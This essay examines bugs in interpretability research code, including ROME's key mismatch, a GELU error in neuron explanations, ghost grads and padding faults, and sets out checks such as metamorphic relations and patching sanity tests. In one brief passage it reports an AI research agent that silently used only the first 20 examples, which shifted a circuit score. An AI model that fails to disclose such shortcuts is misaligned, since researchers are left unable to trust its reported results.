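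The conclusion depends on how much more often correct code gives a believable answer than buggy code does, not on the assumed 30% bug rate. Even if 60 of every 100 experiments had bugs, a plausible result in new territory would lower the chance of a bug only from 60% to 57%. In this example, correct code gives a believable answer 4.5 times as often as buggy code in the mature field, but only 1.125 times as often in new territory. A researcher in new territory would therefore need about 13 independent plausible results to gain as much confidence in the code as one expected result gives in the mature field, and results from the same script are rarely independent.

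### Selective debugging

Gao's rule is good advice about when to search for bugs, but a researcher who searches only then will miss the bugs behind unsurprising results. In the mature field of the example, someone who checked every surprising result and found every bug behind it would catch 24 of the 30 bugs. In new territory, they would catch 6. The essay *Error detection bias in research* points out that researchers suspect their code more after an unexpected result than after an expected one. The bugs they miss therefore tend to be the ones that produced the results they expected.

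Ferman and Finamor asked 1,036 applicants for research posts at the World Bank to estimate how a fictional teaching programme affected test scores. The applicants first saw the results of six real trials of similar programmes, all positive, and more than 87% predicted an effect of about the same size. The dataset marked missing scores as 99, and a separate file explained this. Anyone who overlooked the explanation would treat 99 as a real score.

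The programme's true effect was about zero. In the first of two similar questions, a randomly chosen half of the applicants got a version in which the mistake made the programme look harmful, and the other half got one in which it made the programme look helpful. Applicants who had shown they could do the basic analysis were almost 20% more likely to catch the mistake when it made the programme look harmful.

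A difference of this size can bias the results even when mistakes are equally likely to raise or lower the estimate. Suppose 100 analysts each make one error, which raises the estimate for 50 of them and lowers it for the other 50. If they catch 50% of the errors that raise it and 60% of those that lower it, 25 estimates stay too high and 20 stay too low.

Honest researchers do miss errors, even in published work, when the results look the way they expected. *Fooling Ourselves* (Nuzzo, 2015) cites an analysis of more than 250 psychology papers in which over a tenth of the p-values (a standard measure of statistical significance) were wrong. Of the errors large enough to change whether a result was significant, more than 90% favoured what the researchers expected, though careless checking may not explain all of them. In another case, the statistician Andrew Gelman co-wrote a 2008 paper on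 elections with the sign of one variable reversed, and nobody noticed until a student tried to replicate it five years later. Gelman told Nuzzo that the results had "seemed perfectly reasonable".

Interpretability researchers may lack firm expectations about a result, but they usually hope for one, and they are more likely to look for bugs when they don't get it. Suppose a researcher hopes that an attention head matters. If disabling it changes the score by only 2%, the researcher checks the script, finds that it disabled a head in the wrong layer, and fixes it. If some other bug turns a true 10% change into 60%, the researcher starts writing the paper without checking the script.

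The first published figure can then become what everyone else expects. For example, Robert Millikan's early measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low, and later measurements rose gradually towards the right value over many years. The physicist Richard Feynman thought this happened because physicists looked for reasons to reject a figure far above Millikan's, but looked less hard when their figure was closer to his.

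Physicists have since made a habit of blind analysis, in which they hide the answer from themselves until they have settled the method. The lecture slides *Blind Analyses* describe an early case from the 1930s, when a physicist named Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. Dunnington finished the rest of the calculation before measuring one of the angles it depended on, and warned that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value". Nuzzo describes a later version, in which a computer shifted a team's supernova data by an amount the team didn't know until they had agreed on the analysis.

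An interpretability researcher could blind the analysis by having a program hide the components' identities until the code is final. Blinding stops researchers from checking their work more carefully when they dislike the result, but it does not find bugs. It also suits planned measurements better than early exploration, when researchers have to look at each result to decide what to try next.

### The experimenter's regress

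The sociologist Harry Collins called a deeper form of this problem the experimenter's regress. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, but other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To decide whether a detector worked, they needed to know whether there were waves for it to detect, and they could only find that out with a working detector. Collins argued that another experiment can't settle such a dispute, because scientists would first have to agree that the experiment was a good one, and that the dispute ends only when enough of them are persuaded.

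Interpretability researchers face the same circular problem when they test a new method. Suppose a team invents a way to find the plans a language model makes before it writes a sentence, and their code finds none. The model may not make plans, the method may be unable to detect them, or the code may have a bug. If the code does find plans, that alone doesn't prove the method works, because the team doesn't yet know whether the model makes plans.

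Collins's conclusion may be too pessimistic, since scientists can test an instrument on something they understand. Weber's critics fed pulses of known strength into their detectors, much as interpretability researchers try a method on a small model built to have a known answer. Such tests can show that an instrument is broken. But as Collins pointed out, unless the unknown signal resembles the known one, they don't establish that the instrument will work on it.

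### What is easier about neural networks

Interpretability researchers also have advantages that most scientists lack. They can run a network on the same sentence any number of times, read every activation and change just one of them. A neuroscientist can't record every cell in a brain, or return it to exactly the same state to repeat an experiment.

These experiments also take little compute. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons instead of a sample. *Same behavior, different mechanism* tested all 16,384 subsets of 14 attention heads in GPT-2 small on 2,048 pairs of prompts.

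This access makes the code question much easier to answer. A researcher who wants to disable a head can print its output before and after, and confirm that the script changed it and left the other heads in that layer alone. The researcher can do this without any idea of what the head does. Although a bug may not be visible in the final percentage, the researcher can often find it by looking at the intermediate steps.

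Reruns are not always exact, however. To save memory, Yavuz ran some models in a 16-bit number format, where rounding can depend on how many inputs the computer processes at once (the batch size). When Yavuz repeated some of the measurements with a different batch size, the largest difference was between 0.125 and 0.5 points, depending on the model. In the invented example, the gap between "Mary" and "John" was 3.0 points, so an error of 0.5 would be a sixth of it. More precise number formats reduce the problem. Even an exact rerun shows only that the result is repeatable, not that it is correct, because a script with the wrong layer number will disable the wrong head every time.

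Quick experiments can also make selective debugging worse. A researcher who can try thirty versions of an analysis in an afternoon may keep the one with the most attractive result and forget the others. The psychologist Hal Pashler told Nuzzo that people often don't realise how many options they had when they picked the most agreeable one.

### Speed and care

Gao expects that any long and complex project will almost certainly have a bug that invalidates weeks or months of work. Gao says careful testing helps but slows research a lot, and is unsure what the right balance is.

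Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, suggests changing the balance as a project goes on. A 2025 guide by Nanda divides research into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up the results. During exploration, the aim is to learn as much as possible per hour, so Nanda recommends many quick experiments on the smallest model that will do, and thinks it is fine to look closely at a single prompt. Believing something false for a while does little harm at this stage, as long as the researcher keeps trying to disprove it. Nanda argues that the researcher will notice any problems if the experiments are varied enough.

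Standards rise once the researcher has a specific hypothesis. Nanda then advises looking for other explanations, comparing with strong baselines, checking for bugs, and studying randomly chosen examples instead of the most appealing ones. Before publishing, researchers should look for weaknesses in their own case, because the evidence now has to convince someone more sceptical than they are. Nanda estimates that at least half of all papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough.

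Nanda's case for moving fast is strongest when separate experiments can expose each other's mistakes. They can't do this if they all rely on the same faulty function. If the code that disables attention heads starts counting layers at the wrong number, twenty different experiments may all give plausible results about the wrong heads. It makes sense to test shared code, such as the functions that load the model and change its activations, before exploration begins, while a script that draws one chart can be tested later, once the chart matters.

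## Known bugs in interpretability research and what they changed

A mistake in shared code can spread to many studies. The best-documented example in interpretability is a bug in the code for ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for changing one fact that a language model has learned, such as who is president of the United States. Kevin Meng and colleagues published the method in 2022, and other researchers later used it to study how models store facts and to make models forget things. In 2024, two groups independently found that the code did not follow the equation in the paper.

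### ROME and the wrong key

ROME changes one weight matrix in one MLP block and treats that matrix as a lookup table. The input vector is the key, which represents the subject (such as "the United States"), and the output vector is the value, which encodes the information the model has stored about that subject. To insert a new fact, ROME computes a value that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix so that the subject's key produces this value.

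The same subject has a slightly different key in every text. ROME therefore puts random phrases in front of the prompt and averages the resulting keys, so that the edit also works in other contexts. Let k be this average key, k₀ the key from the original prompt alone, v the new value, W the old matrix, and C a fixed matrix that summarises the keys the model usually sees. The new matrix should be:

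W + (v − W k) (kᵀ C⁻¹) / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

As Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Rebuilding ROME*, the released code computed this instead:

W + (v − W k₀) (kᵀ C⁻¹) / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k₀)

The code used k₀ in two of the four places where it should have used k. The obvious test does not reveal this. If the faulty matrix receives the original prompt's key, the result is:

W k₀ + (v − W k₀) × (kᵀ C⁻¹ k₀) / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k₀) = W k₀ + (v − W k₀) = v

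The fraction cancels, so the matrix returns exactly the new value. Researchers usually test an edit by checking whether the model prefers the new fact to the old one on that same prompt. With the faulty code, GPT-J (6 billion weights) passed this test for 99.92% of 5,000 facts.

The denominator should combine k with itself, which always gives a positive number, much as squaring does. The faulty version instead combines two different vectors, so the result can be very close to zero, and dividing by it then makes the change to the matrix enormous.

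Suppose, in an invented example with two-number keys, that k is (1, 0), k₀ is (0.01, 1), the old matrix is a single row of zeros, the new value is 1, and C is the identity matrix. The correct formula adds (1, 0) to the matrix, while the faulty one adds (100, 0). After the faulty edit, the original prompt's key gives 100 × 0.01 = 1, the intended value, but an unrelated key such as (0.5, 0.5) gives 50 instead of the 0.5 it would give after the correct edit. The correct edit fails the usual test in this example, because it returns only 0.01 for the original prompt.

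*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in real models. In GPT-J, the update's denominator averaged 0.04 for facts whose edits broke the model and 12.78 for ordinary facts. One such edit could raise the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 49 to 25,909. With the average key used throughout, the highest perplexity was 52.

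Almost all the facts that broke GPT-J and the smaller GPT-2 XL had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. Both models represent the first token very differently from later ones. Adding a random phrase before the prompt moved the subject away from the start, so k and k₀ differed greatly. Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b avoided the problem because their software puts a special start-of-text token before the prompt. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, these models collapsed too.

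The corrected code inserted only 5% of these same facts in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J, because it edited the model for the average key while the test used the original prompt. Putting a random phrase in front of the test prompt raised both figures to 100%. The usual test therefore favours the faulty code over the corrected code on these facts.

Gupta and colleagues compared the two versions on 5,000 facts in GPT-J, along with a third version that uses the original prompt's key everywhere. They first edited a fresh copy of the model for each fact, then made all 5,000 edits to one copy in sequence. The overall score combines whether the model prefers the new fact, whether it still does when the prompt is reworded, and whether unrelated facts stay the same.

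| Version of ROME | Overall score, separate edits | Overall score, sequential edits | New fact preferred, separate edits | New fact preferred, sequential edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 89.32 | 57.53 | 99.92% | 62.43% |
| Corrected (average key throughout) | 92.22 | 80.20 | 99.74% | 97.92% |
| Original prompt's key throughout | 91.42 | 75.64 | 99.90% | 99.94% |

The bug barely affected the scores for separate edits, because a ruined copy of the model counts as only one case in 5,000. In GPT-2 XL, the overall score for separate edits even fell from 89.35 to 89.18 after the correction. When edits are made in sequence, one bad edit ruins the model for every edit after it. Both consistent versions did much better than the original on sequential edits, so mixing the keys did more harm than using either one consistently.

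Before anyone reported the bug, at least three papers had studied the sudden collapse as a weakness of ROME itself. Gupta and Anumanchipalli had co-written one, and another was *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024). Gupta and colleagues measured how much each edit changed the matrix and found that a separate group of edits changed it far more than the rest. They spent a long time looking for the cause in the method's mathematics, found none, and then turned to the code. Part of the weakness was real, because models still gradually lost ability as edits accumulated, even with the corrected code.

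### OpenAI's neuron explanations

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe what individual neurons in GPT-2 XL respond to. GPT-4 read some texts marked with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote an explanation. It then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. The explanation's score depended on how well these predictions matched the real activations.

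The paper came out in May 2023. On 30 August, OpenAI announced in *Automated interpretability* (2023), the project's public repository of code and data, that it had run GPT-2 incorrectly. The error was in GELU, the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation. GELU has several versions, some faster than others, and their outputs differ slightly. The team had used an optimised version instead of the one GPT-2 uses.

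OpenAI published the size of the errors for GPT-2 small, which it had added to the dataset in July. The median error was 0.0090. The error was below 0.0252 for 90% of activations, below 0.0839 for 99% and below 0.1736 for 99.9%.

The notice does not mention whether any explanation scores changed or how the bug was found, and it gives no error figures for GPT-2 XL, the model in the original paper. The published errors are also hard to judge without knowing how large the activations usually are. An error of 0.009 would hardly affect the score of a neuron that typically reaches 3.0 on the texts that activate it, since that is only 0.3%, but an error of 0.08 could change which tokens seem to activate a neuron most if it never rises above 0.2. Most scores probably changed very little, but confirming this would require rerunning the analysis.

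The scores could not have exposed the bug, because the team used the same faulty activations to write the explanations and to score them. A good description of a slightly wrong neuron would still have scored well. OpenAI says the model behaved very similarly with either version of GELU, so its text would not have looked odd either. Bills and colleagues thank Cathy Yeh for checking their code and noticing concerns about tokenisation, so at least one person who was not an author checked the code without finding the bug. Comparing a few activations with those of a standard copy of GPT-2 would have revealed it.

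### Ghost grads, the bug that helped

During sparse autoencoder training, some latents stop activating on any text. These dead latents take up computing power and contribute nothing. In January 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, introduced a method called ghost grads for reviving them.

Ghost grads adds a term to the training loss that pushes dead latents, those that have not activated for 2 million tokens, towards what the live ones fail to explain. The program first computes the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. It then runs the dead latents alone, with a different activation function that forces them to produce some output, and rescales this output to half the size of the missing part. The extra term measures how far the rescaled output is from the missing part. The team reported that this worked significantly better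 than its earlier method of resampling dead latents.

In February, Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its code had marked every latent as dead and applied ghost grads to all of them for an unspecified number of steps at the start of training. Under the intended rule, no latent could count as dead that early. When the team removed the bug, the training loss got worse, even though the comparison left out the extra ghost grads term. Anthropic gave no figures and did not explain why the bug helped.

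Training loss is usually one of the better checks on such code, but here the loss was lower with the bug. A researcher who judged the correction by loss alone would have put the bug back. That may be sensible if the aim is a lower loss, but it would be a mistake to credit all of the gain to reviving dead latents, since some of it came from pushing every latent at the start.

The February note was also more cautious about ghost grads in general. They had been a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in early experiments on larger ones. In March, Anthropic reported that several earlier improvements no longer helped after other changes to its training code, including bug fixes. The team added notes to its January and February posts saying that its view of ghost grads had changed. A later training recipe on the team's website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, leaves out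 both ghost grads and resampling because fewer than 1% of latents are dead at the end of training.

Ghost grads may therefore have been compensating for faults elsewhere in the code. Anthropic did not say which of its changes made the method unnecessary, so this is only one possible explanation. But any technique that researchers test on code with undiscovered bugs could improve the results only because it offsets one of those bugs, and the benefit would then disappear when someone fixed the bug.

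A mistake in published instructions can cause bugs in other people's code. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes a correction to its instructions for setting an autoencoder's starting weights. The weights should be random numbers between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the length of the activation vector, but an earlier version of the page gave the range as −1/n to 1/n. For activations of length 4,096, this makes the starting weights 64 times too small. Anthropic did not report that its own code had the mistake. Code written from the earlier instructions would have matched the published description and still been wrong.

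### Missing tokens and wrong positions

Leaving out the start-of-text token, which protected some models from ROME's bug, has caused other errors. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) compares its activations for SAE latents in GPT-2 small with those on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring such latents. The median correlation between the two sets was 0.082 without the start-of-text token and 0.978 with it.

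The cause was again the unusual first token. Without the start-of-text token, the first word of the text took its place, and its residual stream vector was 29.4 times as long as the median for the other words. This word received a median of 84% of the total SAE activation, so anyone who looked for a theme in the results would mostly have been looking at whichever words came first. The published values on Neuronpedia made the fault easy to see, but a researcher who had just trained a new SAE would have had nothing to compare with.

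The same omission can also have little effect on the results. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes it in code that Hayes and colleagues used to measure how often a language model can recite text from its training data. The later team reproduced the published figures exactly, then added the missing token and reran the code, and the measured rate rose slightly. The type of mistake is therefore not enough to predict how much fixing it will change the results.

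Padding errors, in which a program reads a filler position instead of a word, vary just as widely in their effects. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) compares several rules for choosing the position from which a text classifier takes its output. With rules that found the right token, none of the 64 test texts changed label when the other texts in the batch changed. Always reading the last column changed 3 of 64 labels with BERT. Always reading the first column with GPT-2 changed all 64 when the padding moved from one side of the text to the other. These were demonstrations, not errors in published results, but the 3 changed labels would be easy to overlook.

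A missed end-of-turn token nearly distorted a study of AI agents. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied models that ask the user a question when the request is already clear. They edited the models to reduce this and compared each edited model with the original. The agent had to reply with an action and an item's name, such as "d1". With one model, OLMo-3-7B, the program did not stop at the end of the reply, so "d1" ran into the word that introduces the user's next turn and became "d1user", which the program could not read correctly.

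The original model therefore looked worse than it was, which made every edit look better by comparison. The researchers found the bug because the new evaluation did not reproduce the behaviour they had measured in the original model while collecting their data. After they fixed it, the two measurements agreed within 8 percentage points in all 13 comparisons. The researchers disclose that, when they investigated the bug, they knew it had favoured their method. They might have missed it if they had debugged only unfavourable results, so it helped that every evaluation routinely included this comparison.

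Code can also read the wrong position because models split words differently. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) followed how seven models process right and wrong answers to factual questions. The method assumed that each answer was a single token, but Qwen2 1.5B split several answers into pieces, so the code read its activations partway through the answer. The measured preference for the right answer stayed at 0.50 in every layer, as it would for a model that could not tell the answers apart. Marín now thinks this flat result is probably an artefact and leaves open whether small models can tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader could easily have taken the result as evidence that they cannot.

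### Faults in loading and patching models

Zavattari and colleagues found another bug in the same model, OLMo-3-7B, before it could affect their results. They read the model's activations with software that reimplemented the model and left one of the attention weights unfilled, so the activations at the last token of the prompt were the same regardless of the rest of the prompt. An automatic check, which required different prompts to produce different activations, found them bit-for-bit identical. The researchers excluded the model, then brought it back using software that ran the original code. They say that without the check they would have run probes and patches on meaningless activations.

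A third bug gave them more trouble. Their interpretability software adjusts a model's weights when it loads them, which changes the values in the residual stream, but they were using an SAE that its makers had trained on unadjusted values. They found the mismatch by reading the code after seeing a suspiciously high reconstruction error of 8.65. Fixing it only lowered the error to 8.58.

Most of the high error came from how the researchers calculated it. They divided by the variation between prompts, which was very small because the prompts came in nearly identical pairs. An error measure without this problem gave 0.18. In this case, the researchers could not have used the original measure to tell broken code from working code. They never measured how much the bug affected their later analysis.

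Marín found a likely patching fault because some of the results were impossible. The experiment ran a model on a question followed by the wrong answer, and copied in the state of one layer from a run with the right answer. A recovery score measured how far this restored the model's output for the right answer:

recovery = (patched score − wrong-run score) / (right-run score − wrong-run score)

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the output completely. In StableLM-2 1.6B, average recovery was about 1.0 or more at every layer, and reached 1.38 on one group of questions. Marín concluded that the patch was invalid and excluded the model. The likely cause is that StableLM-2 stores its layers under a different name from the experiment's other two models. Marín had confirmed that the code copied the right states for those two, but had not confirmed this for StableLM-2.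 Marín has not yet reported a corrected run.

The results that Marín kept may also have a problem. Recovery was close to 0 on average in LLaMA-2 13B and small and erratic in Mistral 7B, which Marín takes as a sign that no single layer holds the answer. But as Marín describes the experiment, the two runs differ only in their last token, and in these models a token can't affect the states at earlier tokens. Copying the state at the last token from one run to the other should therefore restore the output completely at any layer, for a recovery of exactly 1. On this reasoning, full recovery at every layer in StableLM-2 is expected, but a value of 1.38 is suspicious. The low values in the other two models are harder to explain and may come from another fault in the code.

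Code that is right for one model can be wrong for another with a slightly different design. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurement failures that produced believable numbers, some caused by the code and others by the measure itself. One affects measurements of the OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 models, which rescale the output of each attention block before adding it to the residual stream. A calculation that skips this step makes each head's contribution look about three times as large as it is.

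Reblitz-Richardson caught the fault by adding up all the heads' contributions and comparing the total with what the block had written to the residual stream. The comparison has to reject totals that are too high as well as too low. A researcher who only required the heads to account for, say, at least 90% of the output would have accepted 300%.

### What the bugs did to the results

Some of these bugs created a phenomenon that was not in the model. ROME's bug caused sudden collapses that several papers then studied. The wrong token position made Qwen2 1.5B look unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the unfilled attention weight would have made OLMo-3-7B look as if it ignored its context. Bugs like these can be easier to find because the results sometimes look strange, but researchers may explain those results with a theory about the model instead of looking for a bug.

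Other bugs changed numbers without making them look wrong. The GELU error changed activations slightly, the missing token in the memorisation study slightly changed a rate, and the skipped rescaling step tripled the apparent contribution of each head. ROME's bug lowered GPT-J's score on separate edits by about three points. As with the gradient accumulation bug, a researcher usually needs a second number to compare against to notice such a change.

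Of the bugs here, only the ghost grads bug improved what the researchers were trying to improve. There may be many more like it that researchers have missed because they look for bugs mostly when results are disappointing.

We can't tell from these cases how common bugs are in interpretability, because they include only bugs that somebody found and disclosed. Researchers may fix a bug before publication without mentioning it, since most papers have no list like Zavattari and colleagues'. People find other faults only when they repeat the work. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), for example, a circuit's score changed from 0.66 to 0.72 on replication because an AI research agent had used only the first 20 examples without reporting it. ROME's bug lasted about two years in public code that many people used, including people studying its effects. A small number of published corrections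 could mean that bugs are rare or that few people have looked for them.

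## Tests that need no known answer

People found many known bugs when two numbers that should have matched did not. Researchers can plan such comparisons in advance without knowing what either number should be.

### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a rule that connects a program's outputs on related inputs. For example, sin(π − x) = sin x for every x. A programmer who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 still knows that a sine function should return the same value for 1.234 and for π − 1.234, which is about 1.908. Suppose the function stops the sine series too early, at x − x³/6 + x⁵/120. It returns 0.9447 for the first input and 0.9612 for the second. Either value alone could be a sine, but the two should be equal, so the code is wrong.

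A function that returned 2 sin x would pass this test. A second relation, sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, would expose it, but a function that returned sin 3x would pass both. Satisfying every such relation is therefore necessary for code to be correct, but not sufficient.

T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 for programs that have no oracle. *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2010) applied it to two programs that assign labels to examples. One used k-nearest neighbours, the method behind the gzip text classifier, and the other used naive Bayes, which treats each attribute of an example as separate evidence for or against each label.

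They listed 11 relations. For example, changing the order of the attributes or adding an attribute that has the same value for every example should not change the predicted label. Renaming the labels should change the prediction to the new name. Adding the test example to the training data with its predicted label should leave the prediction the same.

Some relations that seem obvious do not always hold. For example, removing a class that a nearest-neighbour program did not choose can change its prediction. Suppose that, of the seven nearest neighbours, three have label A, two have B and two have C, so the program picks A. Without class C, the next two neighbours may both be B, and B then wins by four to three. The prediction cannot change if the program uses only one neighbour. A tester therefore has to work out whether correct code could break a relation before calling a violation a bug.

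Xie and colleagues tried the relations on Weka, a popular machine learning package. Its nearest-neighbour code broke only relations that correct code may break. Its naive Bayes code broke several that the researchers considered necessary, partly because it rounded the data. It also gave some probability to labels that never appeared in the training data. With eight training examples and six possible labels, a label with no examples got 7%. This comes from a standard smoothing formula, so a programmer who chose it deliberately might not call the result a bug.

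The approach also works on newer software. *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing* (2025) describes a tool that applies four metamorphic relations to the structure of whole models. The tool found 31 new bugs in deep learning frameworks, 27 of them confirmed.

### Testing the tests with deliberate bugs

A mutation test measures how many bugs a set of tests can catch. The tester makes small changes to the code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and counts how many of the altered versions, called mutants, fail at least one test.

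Xie and colleagues used a tool to make 30 random mutants of each classifier. After they discarded those that crashed or would not compile, 24 nearest-neighbour and 26 naive Bayes mutants remained. With 300 random inputs, the relations caught 19 of the nearest-neighbour mutants and 20 of the naive Bayes mutants. Xie and colleagues judged that seven of the 11 uncaught mutants could not have behaved differently from the original programs under these tests. Excluding those seven, the relations caught about 91% of the mutants for both programs.

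Whether a test caught a mutant depended on the number of inputs and the choice of relations. One nearest-neighbour mutant broke only two relations, the first on 4.67% of inputs and the second on 3%. With ten inputs, a tester would have had about a 38% chance of seeing the first relation broken. Rescaling the data exposed 18 naive Bayes mutants but no nearest-neighbour mutants.

Xie and colleagues then measured the mutants' accuracy by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a classifier on most of the data and tests it on the rest. On the easiest data, the original nearest-neighbour program had an error rate of 0.06%. One mutant used `=` instead of `+=` when calculating the distance between two examples, so each attribute's squared difference overwrote the last instead of being added to it, and only the final one of the five attributes counted. The mutant's error rate was only 1.55%, which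 most people would consider excellent, but it violated six of the relations.

The relations also caught another mutant, which had the same error rate as the original on all three kinds of data in the experiment. A good cross-validation score therefore did not show that the code was correct. On harder data, the `=` mutant's error rate was 10.58%, compared with 3.95% for the original. Someone who had only the faulty program could easily have blamed the data for the errors.

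Mutation tests can also make a set of tests look better than it is, because random changes to operators resemble typing errors more than misunderstandings. Gwardys's tool, for example, caught most of the inserted bugs but could detect few of the real ones.

### A test set for activation patching

Interpretability researchers can write similar tests. Suppose a researcher patches activations on the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink. On this clean sentence, the model scores "Mary" 3.0 points above "John". On a corrupted sentence, in which Mary gives the drink, the same difference is −1.0. The researcher copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and calculates restoration, which has the same formula as Marín's recovery score:

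restoration = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the patch raises the difference from −1.0 to 1.0, restoration is (1.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0), or 0.5. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applies the formula to a model whose output is a single number.

Nobody knows in advance what a particular head should score, but the researcher does know what should happen in three special cases:

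- Patching nothing must give 0, because the model simply repeats the corrupted run.
- Patching the whole residual stream at one layer, for every token, must give 1. Later layers receive nothing except the stream, so the model has to finish exactly as it did on the clean sentence. The two sentences need the same number of tokens.
- Patching a run into itself must change nothing, because each activation goes back to where it came from.

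The table shows how five invented bugs would affect these tests.

| Bug | Patch nothing | Patch the whole stream | Patch a run into itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copied activation never reaches the model | 0 | 0 (fails) | No change |
| The score divides by 3.0 instead of 4.0 | 0 | 1.33 (fails) | No change |
| The score is just patched / clean | −0.33 (fails) | 1 | No change |
| The script reads one head and writes to the next | 0 | 1 | Output changes (fails) |
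| The results have the wrong head labels | 0 | 1 | No change |

Each of the first four bugs fails only one test, so leaving out any of the three tests would miss at least one bug. The last bug passes all three tests and could easily happen with GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, so the results fill a 12 × 12 table. If the script swaps rows and columns before it adds the labels, every score is still correct, but most are assigned to the wrong head. For example, the script reports the score of head 9 in layer 6 as that of head 6 in layer 9.

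To catch this, the researcher can pick a head with a clearly nonzero score and set its output weights to zero. The head can no longer affect anything, so the script must now report exactly 0 for it. The head's number has to differ from its layer's number, or swapping rows and columns would leave its score in the same place.

The tests also catch a script that patches in the wrong direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying clean activations into the corrupted run shows whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run shows whether the behaviour depends on the clean ones. If the script swapped the two runs, patching nothing would give 1 and patching the whole stream would give 0.

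The researcher has to work out the expected values from the formula that the script uses. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) always makes the denominator positive, so that pushing the model towards a wrong answer doesn't raise a patch's score. If the clean run favours the right name less than the corrupted run does, patching everything gives −1 instead of 1, and a tester who always expected 1 would report a bug that isn't there.

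Very small denominators also turn tiny differences into huge scores. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) leaves out prompt pairs with this problem, which reduced one set from 256 pairs to 229.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) allows a related test. Its patch moves the activations at every position in a layer a chosen fraction of the way from their clean values to their corrupted ones. At the full distance, the model's output must change by the same amount whichever layer is patched. The paper divides each change by the change at the full distance. A script that did this separately for each layer would always give 1 at the full distance, so a tester should compare the undivided changes.

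*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a library that runs some checks of this kind whenever it loads a model. The checks confirm that activations have the expected shapes, that attention weights add up to 1, and that interventions change the output. They caught a real problem on the day the problem appeared. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return a tensor directly instead of inside a list-like container. Old code that took the first item in the container would now get the first sentence of the batch. Dumas says the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, and describes the library's tests as sanity checks that may miss subtle bugs.

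All these tests check the code. They would still pass if the researcher used probabilities instead of score differences, although *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that this choice changes which tokens appear to matter.

### More relations for interpretability code

The residual stream is a sum, so a token's starting vector plus everything the layers add must equal the stream. Reblitz-Richardson used this fact to catch head contributions that were about three times too large. The check also exposes missing terms. Each attention block in GPT-2 adds a fixed vector that belongs to no head, so a script that adds up only the heads will not match the block's output. The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so the check can't detect swapped labels.

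Researchers often judge an SAE by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much the loss rises. They can first replace the SAE with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The loss must then stay the same. Suppose the loss is normally 3.20, but 3.35 with the SAE and 3.28 with the identity. The code that swaps the activations is itself raising the loss, and the SAE is probably better than it looks.

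This check would have missed the bug that Zavattari and colleagues found, in which the software adjusted the activations before passing them to an SAE trained on unadjusted ones. The identity function returns any values unchanged, whether or not they are the kind the SAE was trained on.

A sentence should also get the same result whether the program runs it alone or pads it to fit in a batch with longer sentences. Comparing the two results exposes code that reads a padding position, as well as bugs like the one in GCViT, where one image's prediction depended on the other images in its batch. Small rounding differences are normal, and some models give different results by design, such as those that rescale activations using the batch average.

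Some methods use gradients to estimate the effect of patching every component at once, so the gradients need their own check. The researcher can change an input slightly and see whether the output changes by the amount the gradient predicts. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) uses the example of log(3/x), whose derivative is −1/x, or −0.5 at x = 2. Between x = 1.99 and x = 2.01 the function changes by −0.0100001, which divided by 0.02 gives −0.500004. Code that failed to multiply by the derivative of the inner function, 3/x, would return 0.667.

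The change must not be too small. The common 32-bit number format holds about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00000001 to 2 gives exactly 2 and the measured slope is zero. With patching, the researcher can move an activation 1% of the way towards its clean value and compare the effect with 1% of the gradient's estimate for a full patch. The full estimate may be far off even if the code is correct, because a network's output does not change in proportion to the change in the activation.

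### Comparing two implementations

A differential test runs two independent implementations on the same input and compares their outputs. For instance, a researcher could compare a fast patching script with a slow, simple one that patches a single component at a time. Seca describes a tool, Audee, that found 26 previously unknown bugs in deep learning frameworks by comparing the frameworks with each other.

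*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) compares Hugging Face's versions of language models with those in vLLM, a program that runs models faster. The two versions may do the same calculation in different steps, and for GPT-2, one stores some weight matrices with rows and columns swapped relative to the other. The researchers' tool matches intermediate values as well as final outputs, which helps show where a fault begins. It caught 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new problems that developers confirmed.

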